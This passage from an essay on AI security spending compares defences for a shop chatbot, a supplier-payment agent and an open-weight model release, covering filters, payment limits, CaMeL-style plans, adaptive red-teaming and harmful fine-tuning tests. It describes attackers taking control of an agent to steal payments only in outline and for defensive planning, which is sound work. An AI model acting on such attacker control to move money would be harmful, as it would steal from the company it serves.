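The shop should put most of the money into cheap measures it can apply everywhere. It can use the model provider's standard filters, keep the chatbot away from private data, save the conversations, and let an employee turn the chatbot off. A day of testing before the launch, and another whenever the model changes, would catch the most obvious faults. After that, the shop can sensibly wait to see what goes wrong, because it can survive an insulting reply and will probably hear about it. Very strict filters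 could drive away customers and cost the shop more than the attacks would.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers needs a different mix of attack and defence, because a bank can reverse only some of the agent's mistakes. Payment limits come first. If the software allows ten payments a day of up to $500 each without approval, an attacker who completely controls the model can steal at most $5,000 in a day. A list of approved suppliers and a day's delay before the first payment to a new one would reduce the likely loss further. Paying invoices also follows predictable steps, so a fixed plan like CaMeL's should block fewer legitimate tasks than it would for a general assistant.

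The company should then pay for adaptive attacks, first on the software that enforces the limits and then on the whole product, because a fault in that software could turn a loss of $5,000 into one that the company can't survive. It can learn from real attacks that stay below the limit, as long as someone compares each day's payments with the orders, but it should treat larger losses as though it had only one chance to prevent them.

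The developer of an open-weight model has only one chance, so it has to do nearly all its testing before release. It should spend heavily on having experts fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and very little on filters, which won't protect the copies that other people run.

Böhme and Moore's defender buys no defences and accepts the attacks when it has only one chance and a great deal of uncertainty. A developer can instead keep the weights private. It could offer the model as a hosted service for several months, watch how people attack it, let vetted outsiders fine-tune it on the developer's own computers, and release the weights only if the results are reassuring. The developer would then get some of the repeated chances it would lose by releasing the weights immediately, though it would still learn nothing about the methods attackers will invent after the release.
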